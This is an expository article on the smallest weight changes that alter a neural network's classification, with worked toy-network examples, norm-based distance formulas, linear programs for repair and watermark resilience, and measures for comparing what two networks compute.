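# Distances between neural networks and the smallest weight changes that alter a classification

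## The nearest network that classifies differently

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which are set by training on examples. Changing the weights changes the classifier. For a trained network and a given input, one can look for the smallest weight change that gives the input a different class. The size of that change is the distance from the original network to the nearest network that classifies the input differently.

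An engineer repairing a network looks for this smallest change when retraining would cost too much and the engineer wants to correct some known misclassified inputs while disturbing little else. Some network owners plant a watermark, a set of secret inputs that the network labels in deliberately odd ways, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. They need to know how much a thief can alter the copy before the odd labels disappear. Faults and tampering can also change a network's weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists flipped bits in memory, radiation upsets, device variation in analog chips, and the rounding that comes with storing weights at lower precision. A short distance is better for the engineer making a repair, while a long one is better for watermark owners and anyone guarding against faults or tampering.

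### A network with eight weights

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a toy network small enough to work out on paper. It has three layers of two units each, and every unit holds one number. The first layer holds the input, x₁ and x₂. Each unit in the middle or "hidden" layer takes a weighted sum of the two inputs and then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The output units take weighted sums of the hidden values h₁ and h₂, without a ReLU. The weights are the multipliers in these sums:

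- h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ − 2·x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2·x₁ − 1·x₂)
- score of class 1 = 1·h₁ − 1·h₂
- score of class 2 = −1·h₁ + 1·h₂

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. The toy network has biases of zero, but biases are stored numbers like the weights, and a repair can change them too. For instance, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the combined change to weights and biases.

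On the input (3, 4), the first hidden unit receives 3 − 8 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second receives 6 − 4 = 2. So the hidden values are (0, 2), and the scores are (−2, 2). The network's answer is the class with the highest score, here class 2.

The margin is the chosen class's score minus a rival's, in this case 2 − (−2) = 4. Scores are often called logits, and papers vary in how they name and define the margin. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, subtract the best rival's score from the true class's score, so a misclassified input has a negative margin. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, a method for repairing language classifiers, do much the same with a target class and call the result the decision gap.

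### A yes-or-no question and a search

Let θ be the network's weights and δ the modification, which is the list of differences between the changed weights and the original ones. The changed network has weights θ + δ and the same architecture, meaning the same layers with the same number of units in each. The size of the modification, ‖δ‖, depends on which of several competing norms is used to define it.

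Goldberger and colleagues separate two problems. The modification problem starts with a network, a finite set of inputs, a condition on how the network should classify them, and a budget ε. The task is to decide whether some network within distance ε of the original meets the condition. The minimal modification problem has no budget, and the task is to find the network that meets the condition with the smallest ‖δ‖. If the original network already meets the condition, the distance is zero.

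The condition can take several forms. A watermark thief only needs the network to give an input a different label. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, want to repair the network, so they specify the correct label for every input in the set. Hsu and colleagues add a second set of inputs whose labels must not change.

Suppose that the toy network should put (3, 4) in class 1, and that only one weight may change, the −1 that connects h₂ to the score of class 1. Adding c to this weight makes that score 2(−1 + c), while the score of class 2 stays at 2. The classes tie at c = 2, and class 1 wins for any larger c. No nearest network exists, because for any c above 2 there is a smaller one that also works. Goldberger and colleagues allow ties in their example, requiring only that the first score be at least as high as the second. Refaeli and Katz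 require a small gap μ between the scores, which is 0.1 in their own toy example. With that gap, the distance here is 2.05.

The smallest change can be read off directly when there is one weight, but not when there are thousands. In that case, binary search can find it by repeatedly solving the yes-or-no version of the problem. If ties are accepted, and a change of 0 is known to be too small and a change of 3 large enough, the search can start with the range from 0 to 3.

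1. Try a budget of 1.5. The score of class 1 can reach only 1, so the answer is no, and the distance lies between 1.5 and 3.
2. Try 2.25, halfway. The score can reach 2.5, so the answer is yes, and the distance lies between 1.5 and 2.25.
3. Try 1.875. The score can reach only 1.75, so the answer is no, and the distance lies between 1.875 and 2.25.

Each question halves the interval, so after ten questions it is about 0.003 wide. The method relies on a yes never turning back into a no as the budget grows, which holds because every network within 1.5 of the original is also within 2.25 of it. It also relies on the procedure that answers the questions. Goldberger and colleagues note that if that procedure is sound (its answers are always right) and complete (it always reaches an answer), the search for the minimum is too, up to the chosen tolerance.

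### Moving the weights instead of the input

The better-known way to change a classification is to alter the input rather than the network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversarial example as a normal, correctly classified input with a slight perturbation that causes a misclassification. The toy network is fairly resistant to this at (3, 4). For class 1 to win, x₁ must be larger than 2x₂ and smaller than −x₂, which is only possible when x₂ is negative, so an attacker has to lower the second coordinate by more than 4. For example, the network assigns the input (0, −0.1) to class 1, with hidden values 0.2 and 0.1.

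In the weight version, the input stays fixed at (3, 4) and the weights change. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) contrast an adversarial attacker, who perturbs an image while the weights stay constant, with a watermark remover, who perturbs the weights while the secret inputs stay constant. The two distances have different units, so the change of 2 in one weight that alters the toy network's classification can't be compared with the change of more than 4 needed in one input.

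Changing the weights instead of the input can also introduce products of unknowns into the scores. If weights in both layers of the toy network change, the unknown change in the first layer is multiplied by the unknown change in the second. This doesn't happen when only the input changes, because every weight is then a constant. Wurm proves that such products can make a question much harder, even in a network with no ReLUs.

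Attempts to solve either version often use linear programming or network verification. Linear programming finds the smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers do this efficiently even for large problems. Network verification checks whether any input in a stated region leads a network to a stated output, usually an unwanted one. A verifier returns either such an input or a proof that none exists.

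The tools are related. Once we fix which ReLUs pass their sum through and which output 0, the network is linear in its input, and a linear program settles the question for that pattern. But the number of patterns can double with every hidden unit. The toy network has at most four. A network with 150 hidden units, the size that Goldberger and colleagues used in their watermark experiments, could have 2¹⁵⁰, a number with 46 digits. Verifiers avoid going through them all, but verification is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. In 2017 Carlini and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred units. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid progress since then in the size of network that verifiers can handle. Annual competitions track this progress. *The 7th International Verification of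 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware to compare scalability and speed.

These methods all search over inputs. To apply them to weights, Goldberger and colleagues build a second network whose inputs are the weight changes.

### Upper and lower bounds

Any modification that changes the classification gives an upper bound on the distance, however it was found. Adding 2.5 to the single weight in the example makes class 1 win by 3 to 2, so the nearest network that classifies differently is at most 2.5 away. A lower bound requires a proof that no modification up to a given size changes the classification. For the single weight, the proof is that the score of class 1 stays below 2 whenever c is below 2.

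When all eight weights can change, the upper bound of 2.5 still holds because that modification is still available, but the lower bound of 2 no longer holds. One can raise the −1 to 0.5 and lower the weight connecting h₂ to the class 2 score from 1 to −0.5. The scores become 1 and −1, so class 1 wins, and neither weight has moved by more than 1.5. Whether this network is nearer depends on the norm, since the total change has risen to 3. Researchers often let only one layer change to keep the problem manageable, but a distance that is exact for one layer is only an upper bound for the whole network.

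Carlini and colleagues measured how loose an upper bound can be for changes to the input rather than the weights, using a small digit-recognition network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They found adversarial examples with a strong iterative gradient-based attack, then used a verifier inside a binary search to close in on the true minimum distance. In the 38 of 90 cases where the verifier finished, the attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.042 (the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the true minimum averaged 0.038. These averages are close, but in many individual cases the minimum was 30 or 40 percent below the best distance the attack had found. In the other 52 cases the verifier ran out of time, which left only an upper bound.

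When no procedure can decide every case, researchers search separately for upper and lower bounds on the smallest change that alters a classification. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does this for changes to inputs. It finds the upper bound with an attack, halving the allowed perturbation when the attack succeeds and doubling it when the attack fails. It finds the lower bound with linear programs that approximate the network, doubling the perturbation for as long as they can prove the classification safe. The tightest of these linear programs take so much computation that the experiment covers only ten images from each of two datasets.

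Which bound is useful depends on the purpose. An upper bound is enough for repairing a network, because the change has to work, while making it the smallest possible is preferable but not necessary. Hsu and colleagues' repairs provide such a bound. Their method uses an approximation of the network to keep the weight change small. A check on the real network confirms that the corrected inputs have the required margin, but the procedure does not rule out a smaller repair.

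A watermark owner needs the lower bound. Goldberger and colleagues call a set of watermarks δ-resilient if every network within distance δ of the original gives each of them its original label. (Here δ is the budget written ε above, not a modification.) The minimal modification problem measures this resilience, because the watermarks are resilient for every δ smaller than the distance to the nearest network that changes at least one label. This standard is strict, since losing one watermark out of a hundred violates it. Bansal and colleagues require only that the network still label a large enough share of the secret inputs as planned. They prove that a version of this test, which takes the median result over copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, has the same outcome after any modification below a certain size.

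Without a proof, an owner has to rely on attacks, and a failed attack gives no bound, because a better one might succeed with a smaller change. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) lists further training, pruning (deleting weights) and distillation (training one network to imitate another) among the operations that can damage or remove a watermark. Bansal and colleagues recount that several early schemes were claimed to resist removal, but other researchers later removed the watermarks by combining such methods. Goldberger and colleagues measured one of those schemes.

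## Weight norms and changes to the output layer

Goldberger and colleagues measured the distance from a watermarked network to the nearest network that had lost the watermark. For one watermark, this distance was about 35.3 in the L1 norm and about 0.32 in the L∞ norm. The figures differ because the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the weight changes, while the L∞ norm takes only the largest. When only the output layer can change, short formulas give the distance in each norm.

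### Three ways to measure a list of changes

Write the individual weight changes in a modification δ as δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ. Three norms are in common use:

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line length
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest single change

A fourth measure, L0, ignores the sizes and only counts how many weights changed.

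Goldberger and colleagues illustrate the norms with a second version of the eight-weight network. The weights from x₁ to the two hidden units change from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 1, and those from x₂ change from −2 and −1 to −3 and −0.5. The weights from h₁ to the two classes change from 1 and −1 to 0.5 and −1.5, and those from h₂ do not change. The absolute changes are 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The L1 distance between the two networks is the sum of these changes, 4. The L∞ distance is the largest change, 1, and the L2 distance is √3, or about 1.73.

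On the input (3, 4), the second network has hidden values (0, 1) and scores (−1, 1), so its output is still class 2. The modification has L1 size 4 but does not change the label, even though changing one well-chosen weight by 2 is enough to produce a tie. The effect of a modification therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

For any list of n changes, the norms obey a chain of inequalities:

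‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

For the two toy networks, the chain of inequalities is 1 ≤ 1.73 ≤ 4 ≤ 4.90 ≤ 8. All three norms are equal when only one weight changes. They differ most when every weight changes by the same amount, in which case L1 is n times L∞.

With eight weights, the L1 and L∞ sizes of a modification differ by at most a factor of eight, but real networks have far more weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses a version of the image classifier SqueezeNet with 727,626 weights and biases. Adding 0.001 to each of them is a modification of size 0.001 in L∞, about 0.85 in L2 and about 728 in L1. A proof that covers all modifications up to size 1 in L1 would therefore not cover this one.

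The chain also converts lower bounds from one norm to another. If no modification smaller than r in L∞ changes the label, then none smaller than r in L1 does either. But a lower bound of r in L1 guarantees a lower bound of only r/n in L∞, which is close to zero for SqueezeNet.

### A layer's weights as a matrix

The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. A change to these weights is a matrix ΔW of the same shape. The Frobenius norm of ΔW is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the L2 norm of those entries treated as a vector.

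The spectral norm of a weight change ΔW is the largest factor by which ΔW can multiply a vector's length. For a layer input h, the change in the layer's outputs, ΔW h, therefore has length at most the spectral norm times ‖h‖₂. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which it can move the outputs. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal when the rank is one.

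Suppose we add 1 to the weight from h₂ to class 1 in the toy network and subtract 1 from the weight from h₂ to class 2. The two scores then change by equal and opposite amounts for any hidden values, so ΔW has rank one. Its Frobenius and spectral norms are both √2.

When a network is compressed, the direction of the weight change matters as much as its size. An engineer can save storage by replacing the output matrix with one of lower rank, keeping the directions in which the original stretches vectors most and discarding the rest. Evans and Tanner show that the margin stays the same if the hidden values lie entirely within the kept input directions, or if the difference between the two classes lies entirely within the kept output directions. Otherwise, discarding the other directions can raise or lower the margin, and the label flips if the margin falls by more than its original value.

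### The exact distance for one input

Suppose that only the weights into the output units can change, with the biases fixed for now. The earlier layers stay the same, so an input's hidden values h do too. For the input (3, 4), h is (0, 2).

Take the chosen class, one rival, and the margin m between them. Let uⱼ be the change in the weight from hidden unit j to the chosen class, and vⱼ the change in the weight from that unit to the rival. The new margin is

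m + (u₁ − v₁)h₁ + (u₂ − v₂)h₂ + …

The classes tie when the margin reaches zero, so the weight changes must reduce it by m, its original value. The minimum size of these changes depends on the norm used to measure them.

In L∞, the limit t applies to each weight separately, so the most effective modification changes every weight that affects the margin by the full t. It lowers the weights into the chosen class and raises those into the rival, or does the reverse where the hidden value is negative, which never happens with a ReLU. This reduces the margin by 2t|hⱼ| for each hidden unit j, and by 2t‖h‖₁ in total. Setting the total equal to the margin m gives t = m/(2‖h‖₁).

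Under the L1 norm, t limits the sum of the absolute weight changes. Changing a weight from hidden unit j by 1 can reduce the margin m by |hⱼ|, so the best modification changes only weights from the unit with the largest |hⱼ|. This reduces the margin by t‖h‖∞, so the margin reaches zero when t = m/‖h‖∞.

The reduction in the margin is the dot product of the list of weight changes and a list that contains each hidden value twice, once with a minus sign. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lists' L2 norms, and the second list has norm √2‖h‖₂. The smallest change therefore has L2 norm m/(√2‖h‖₂), and it moves each weight in proportion to its hidden value.

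| Norm | Distance to a tie | Toy network, m = 4, h = (0, 2) | A nearest modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | m/(2‖h‖₁) | 1 | both weights from h₂ move by 1 |
| L1 | m/‖h‖∞ | 2 | one weight from h₂ moves by 2 |
| L2 | m/(√2‖h‖₂) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | both weights from h₂ move by 1 |

If the new class has to win by a gap μ, m + μ replaces m. A gap of 0.1 therefore gives the earlier L1 figure of 4.1/2 = 2.05.

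A bias behaves like a weight from an extra hidden unit whose value is always 1, so if the output biases can also change, the hidden values for (3, 4) become (0, 2, 1). The L∞ distance falls from 1 to 4/6, or about 0.67, and the L2 distance falls from 1.41 to about 1.26. The L1 distance stays at 2 because the largest hidden value is still 2.

Evans and Tanner derive the L2 distance differently. Their theorem gives the smallest change to one layer, measured in the Frobenius norm, that produces a prescribed set of scores. For the output layer and a single input, the size of that change is the distance between the old and new scores divided by ‖h‖₂. The distance from (−2, 2) to the tie at (0, 0) is 2√2, and ‖h‖₂ is 2, so the size is again √2.

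They also prove a general lower bound for changes anywhere in a network. The bound is the margin divided by the product of a constant that limits how fast the scores can change with the weights and a factor of 1 for L1, √2 for L2 or 2 for L∞. If only the output layer changes, the constant is ‖h‖∞, ‖h‖₂ or ‖h‖₁ respectively, and the bound equals the exact distance.

### Which class wins and which weights move

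Each formula divides the margin by a quantity that depends only on the hidden values and is the same for every rival. The easiest rival to reach is therefore always the runner-up, which has the smallest margin. Goldberger and colleagues report that every one of their 100 watermarks, when removed singly, took the runner-up's label, which is almost inevitable when only the output layer changes.

A repair may need to make a class ranked below the runner-up win. In L1, the formula still works with the margin to that class, because raising the target's score alone until it reaches the top is enough. It also works in L∞, because lowering the scores of all the other classes at the same time adds nothing to the distance. In L2, it can give too small a distance. For example, if the scores are 4, 3.9 and 0 and the third class should win, moving the first and third scores to 2 leaves the second class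 on top with 3.9.

The L1 formula shows that there is always a nearest modification that changes only one weight. Other modifications may be equally near. In the toy network, for example, the change of 2 can be split in any way between the two weights from h₂. In L∞, every weight from a hidden unit with a nonzero value to either of the two competing classes has to change by the full amount.

Goldberger and colleagues show this in a picture of the weight changes for the watermark mentioned at the start. Their output layer has 1,500 weights. The L1 solution changed one of them, and the L∞ solution changed almost all. By the formula, at most 300 needed to change, the 150 into each of the two classes. The L∞ solution can change the other 1,200 as well, because the L∞ distance depends only on the largest change and stays the same if no other change exceeds it.

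The formulas also explain why the L1 distance (35.3) is so much larger than the L∞ distance (0.32). Their ratio is 2‖h‖₁/‖h‖∞, which is about 110 here. So this watermark's hidden values must add up to about 55 times the largest of them, which is plausible for a network with 150 hidden units.

### Several inputs and a linear program

With several inputs, one modification has to satisfy all the requirements at once. The formula for each input then gives only a lower bound on the joint distance. But the hidden values for every input are still constants, so every score is a weighted sum of the unknown changes, and "class 1 scores at least as high as class 2" is a linear inequality. Goldberger and colleagues write out the resulting linear program for the toy network and the L∞ norm. Here w₁ and w₂ are the changes to the weights from h₁ to classes 1 and 2, w₃ and w₄ are the changes to those from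 h₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores:

- minimise M
- subject to M ≥ 0
- −M ≤ wᵢ ≤ M, for each of the four changes
- s₁ = 0·(1 + w₁) + 2·(−1 + w₃)
- s₂ = 0·(−1 + w₂) + 2·(1 + w₄)
- s₁ ≥ s₂

We need the extra variable M because the largest of several numbers is not a weighted sum of them. M must be at least as large as every change, so minimising M makes it equal to the largest change. The solution is w₃ = 1, w₄ = −1 and w₁ = w₂ = 0, which gives M = 1 and matches the formula.

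A second input adds two score equations and one inequality. Suppose (3, 4) should move to class 1 while (1, 0) stays in class 2, and the intended class must lead by at least 1 in each case. The input (1, 0) has hidden values (1, 2) and scores (−1, 1). Correcting (3, 4) alone would take a change of 1.25 in L∞ or 2.5 in L1. Keeping (1, 0) in class 2 as well raises these to 2 and 6.5. The extra changes are to the weights from h₁, which don't affect the scores for (3, 4) because its h₁ is 0.

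Changing the output layer cannot produce every combination of classifications. The input (2, 1) has hidden values (0, 3), exactly 1.5 times those of (3, 4). Without biases, its scores are therefore always 1.5 times those of (3, 4), so no change to the output layer can put the two inputs in different classes, and the linear program has no solution. A bias can separate them. Adding 5 to the bias of class 1 moves (3, 4) to class 1, with scores of 3 and 2, and leaves (2, 1) in class 2, with scores of 2 and 3.

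Hsu and colleagues change the layer before the output layer because it has many more weights to adjust. The output layer has one row of weights per class, so only two rows for a yes-or-no task, and it can't meet all the requirements as the set of inputs grows.

Evans and Tanner require the other inputs to keep their exact scores, not just their labels. When a suitable weight change exists, the smallest one in the Frobenius norm has rank no higher than the number of inputs whose scores change, so a low-rank change is enough to alter the scores of a few inputs. If the hidden values don't allow an exact solution, their formula gives only the closest fit.

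When a solution exists, a linear program can handle a great many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted a digit classifier to give the same label to every image on the straight line between a clean digit and a foggy version of it. In a ReLU network, the hidden values along this line change linearly except where a ReLU switches on or off, and changing the output layer does not move those points. If the required class has the highest score at both ends of a linear segment, it has the highest score everywhere on the segment. This reduced the infinitely many images on a hundred lines to 16,024 points, and repairing the output layer took 18.4 seconds.

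They also repaired the output layer of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, this time on two-dimensional slices of the input space, in 21.2 seconds. They compare this with Goldberger and colleagues, who had handled only three points on the same network after running for days. The comparison is somewhat unfair because when Goldberger and colleagues stopped their program, it was checking whether the modified network obeyed a rule throughout a region of inputs, which is much harder than finding the modification.

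### The L1 distance as a linear program

Once the target labels are fixed, the L1 version of the problem is a linear program, like the L∞ version. Goldberger and colleagues, however, say that the absolute values in the L1 norm prevent them from encoding it as one. They used verification tools for it, which limited them to removing five watermarks at once, compared with all 100 in L∞.

The trick is to split each change into a positive part and a negative part, wᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, with neither part allowed below zero. For the toy network, the program becomes:

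- minimise p₁ + q₁ + p₂ + q₂ + p₃ + q₃ + p₄ + q₄
- subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and qᵢ ≥ 0
- 2·(−1 + p₃ − q₃) ≥ 2·(1 + p₄ − q₄)

This formulation contains no absolute values, but at the minimum pᵢ + qᵢ equals |wᵢ| because at least one part of each pair is zero. If both parts were positive, subtracting the same amount from each would lower the total and leave the change the same. For example, a change of 2 written as 3 − 1 counts as 4, while 2 − 0 counts as only 2. The minimum for the toy network is 2, reached with p₃ = 2, with q₄ = 2, or with any mixture of the two that adds up to 2.

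Splitting doubles the number of variables, so an output layer with 1,500 weights needs 3,000, which a modern solver can handle. Sotoudeh and Thakur treat the technique as standard and note that auxiliary variables let a linear program minimise L1, L∞ or both.

The L2 norm leads to a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. Solvers handle this kind efficiently as well.

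### When any other label will do

A linear program needs a specific target label for every input, but a watermark thief will accept any new label. For a single input, the target can be the label with the second-highest score, because switching to it always takes the smallest weight change. For several inputs, each combination of target labels requires a separate linear program. With ten digit classes and 100 watermarks, each watermark has nine possible new labels, so there are 9¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10⁹⁵.

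No single linear program covers all these possibilities, because a linear program that allows two modifications also allows the one halfway between them. For an input with scores of 2, 0 and 0, raising either the second or the third score by 3 changes the label. The halfway modification raises both by 1.5, and the first class still has the highest score.

Choosing the runner-up as the new class for every input can fail. Suppose that only the biases can change, and that two inputs have scores (1, 0, −0.1) and (0, 1, −0.1). The runner-up is class 2 for the first input and class 1 for the second. Moving both inputs to their runner-ups would require the bias of class 2 to both rise and fall relative to that of class 1, which is impossible. However, adding 1.2 to the bias of class 3 moves both inputs to class 3.

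Sotoudeh and Thakur made a similar simplification with the collision-avoidance network. The safety rule allows either of two turning advisories, but at each point they required the network to choose whichever of the two had scored higher in the original network. Any network that meets this stricter condition also satisfies the rule. However, the smallest change that meets the condition may be larger than the smallest change that satisfies the rule, so they proved minimality only for the stricter condition.

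An exact method has to include the choices in the optimization problem. A mixed-integer linear program does this with extra variables, each set to 0 or 1 to select one of two options. Solvers often finish quickly, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

### Repairing unfair decisions in the final layer

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* applies this approach to classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone is creditworthy or likely to reoffend. Its method, ProF, aims for individual fairness, which means that two people who differ only in a protected attribute (gender, race or age) receive the same decision. The network has one output, and the decision is yes when that output is zero or more.

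Fairness requires every version of a person with a different protected attribute to get the same answer, which can be yes or no. ProF applies this requirement to a repair set of 100 people and gives each person one 0-or-1 variable. If it is 1, the lowest output over all versions of that person must be at least zero. If it is 0, the highest must be below zero. A large constant switches off whichever condition does not apply. A solver minimises the L1 change to the final layer's weights plus the L1 change to its bias, subject to these constraints.

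One person can have infinitely many versions, since some of the fairness rules also allow small differences in attributes such as weekly working hours. The hidden values then range over a region, which ProF has to enclose in a simpler shape. A looser shape requires a larger repair. In the paper's toy example, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. A plain box around the hidden values requires adding 9/140 to each of the two weights, an L1 change of about 0.129. ProF's tighter shape reduces the change to about 0.098, while a change of 0.075 would be enough for the hidden values that the network can actually produce.

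The experiments covered nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Before repair, an average of 9.22 percent of the people in the repair sets had at least one version who got a different decision. ProF reduced this to zero in all nine cases, while three competing methods left between 2.78 and 3.56 percent. Over the full datasets, most of which the method had not used, the rate fell from 10.56 to 0.43 percent. A repair took 18 seconds on average. The number of 0-or-1 variables depends on the number of people in the repair set, not the size of the network. This should help with larger models, but a much larger repair set could still make the problem slow to solve.

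The L1 minimum applies only to the last step. Before running the solver, ProF retunes the earlier layers by gradient descent to bring the hidden values of similar people closer together. It doesn't limit how far the weights in those layers can move. The finished network is provably fair to everyone in the repair set, but a fair network much closer to the original may exist.

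## Distances between what two networks compute

A weight norm measures how much a network's weights change, but someone who changes a network usually cares more about how much its outputs change. The two are only loosely related, since a small weight change can flip a label and some very large ones leave every output unchanged.

### Different weights, same function

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. In the toy network, h₁ has incoming weights 1 and −2 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, while h₂ has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights −1 and 1. If we swap the two units along with their weights, each score is still the sum of the same two terms. On the input (3, 4), the hidden values change from (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the scores are still (−2, 2). But all eight weights have changed, four by 1 and four by 2, so the modification has size 12 in L1, 4.47 in L2 and 2 in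 L∞.

Rescaling a hidden unit also preserves the function. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and its bias by λ, its value grows by a factor of λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the growth. With λ = 10, the weights of h₂ change as follows:

- incoming weights: 2 and −1 become 20 and −10
- outgoing weights: −1 and 1 become −0.1 and 0.1

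On (3, 4), h₂ is now 60 − 40 = 20, and it contributes −2 and 2 to the scores, as before. The same cancellation happens on every input. The modification has size 28.8 in L1, 20.2 in L2 and 18 in L∞, although a change of 1.41 in L2 can be enough to produce a tie. Increasing λ can make the modification arbitrarily large.

Swapping units works with any activation function (the function that a unit applies to its sum), but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, which level off for large inputs. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) point out in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* that swapping leads to isolated points in the space of weights, because a layer has only finitely many orderings, while rescaling traces out continuous paths. Even so, a layer of 150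 hidden units has 150! orderings, a number with 263 digits.

Some networks have further symmetries. If a hidden unit outputs 0 on every input, for instance, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. But *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) credits Phuong and Lampert with showing that every architecture has some ReLU networks for which swapping and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function.

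These symmetries also affect the distance to the nearest network that classifies differently. After the tenfold rescaling, the hidden values for (3, 4) are (0, 20), so the output-layer formulas give 0.1 in L∞, 0.2 in L1 and 0.14 in L2. These distances are a tenth of their earlier values, although the network computes the same function. Rescaling in the other direction multiplies the output-layer distances by ten, but also multiplies the effect of a change to the incoming weights by ten. Two watermark owners whose networks behave identically could therefore measure very different resilience.

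Research on flat minima met the same difficulty. A trained network is flat if its training loss rises slowly as its weights move away from their trained values, and many researchers believed that flat networks do better on new data. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling can change many flatness measures arbitrarily without changing any output, as Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) describe in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. When Zhang and colleagues trained rescaled networks further, the networks quickly returned to more typical flatness. This suggests that very lopsided scales rarely arise by accident, but an owner or a thief could introduce them on purpose.

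One remedy is to put both networks into a standard form before comparing them. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have size 1. Both versions of h₂ then have incoming weights 2/3 and −1/3 and outgoing weights −3 and 3. This removes differences in scale but not in the order of the hidden units. Gonon and colleagues also define a distance that rescaling doesn't affect, the path-metric, from products of weights along each route through the network. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same ambiguity in the weights and compares the regions of input space in which the units are active.

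### Comparing the outputs

A more direct approach is to give both networks the same inputs and compare their outputs. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines function-space distance as the expected difference between the two networks' outputs over the training distribution. This definition does not specify how to measure the difference on one input, and an average is the wrong summary for some purposes. Four measures are useful here.

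If f(x) is the original network's list of scores on input x and g(x) is the changed network's, the average squared difference is the mean of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over the inputs.

The average KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the two networks' class probabilities differ, on average across inputs. A function called softmax turns each network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the original network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂, … on an input and the changed network gives them q₁, q₂, …, the divergence on that input is p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …. It is zero when the probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

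The disagreement rate between two networks f and g is the share of inputs that they label differently. The worst-case difference is the largest value of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over a chosen region of inputs.

Suppose we add 2.5 to the toy network's weight from h₂ to class 1, and the data consist of two inputs, (3, 4) and (−1, −1). On (3, 4), the scores change from (−2, 2) to (3, 2). On (−1, −1), the hidden values are (1, 0), so the change has no effect. The squared differences are 25 and 0, which average 12.5, and the disagreement rate is 50 percent. The probabilities for (3, 4) change from (0.018, 0.982) to (0.731, 0.269), a KL divergence of 1.21, which averages to 0.60 over the two inputs. KL divergence depends on which network comes first, and reversing the order gives 2.36 for (3, 4).

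Among inputs with both coordinates between 0 and 4, the worst case is (4, 0), where h₂ reaches its maximum of 8 and the score of class 1 moves by 20. Over all possible inputs, the worst case is infinite because h₂ can grow without limit.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference | sample inputs | whether any label changes |
| Average KL divergence | sample inputs and class probabilities | labels that flip near a tie |
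| Disagreement rate | sample inputs | margins that shrink without a flip |
| Worst-case difference | a region and a way to bound the outputs throughout it | how often such inputs occur |

None of the four needs correct labels, since the original network supplies the reference.

The measures can give very different results. Adding 5 to the bias of both classes gives a squared difference of 50 on every input but leaves the probabilities and labels unchanged. Changing the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the label, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The disagreement rate counts that flip, but it can't guide a gradient-based search because a slight change in the weights usually changes no labels, so the rate's gradient is zero.

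All three averages also depend on the choice of inputs. A thief can remove a watermark and leave the labels of ordinary images almost untouched, because the secret inputs hardly ever appear among them. Two networks can even have an average of zero over a dataset and still compute different functions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes changes to the first layer in directions that the data never use. For example, if one pixel is 0 in every image, the weights from that pixel can take any values without affecting the outputs on those images. The outputs would differ on a new image where that pixel is bright.

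### Weight and function distances during training

In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tested how closely the two kinds of distance agree. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared its successive versions. For each pair, they computed the L2 distance between the weights and an L2 distance between their class probabilities on a batch of images.

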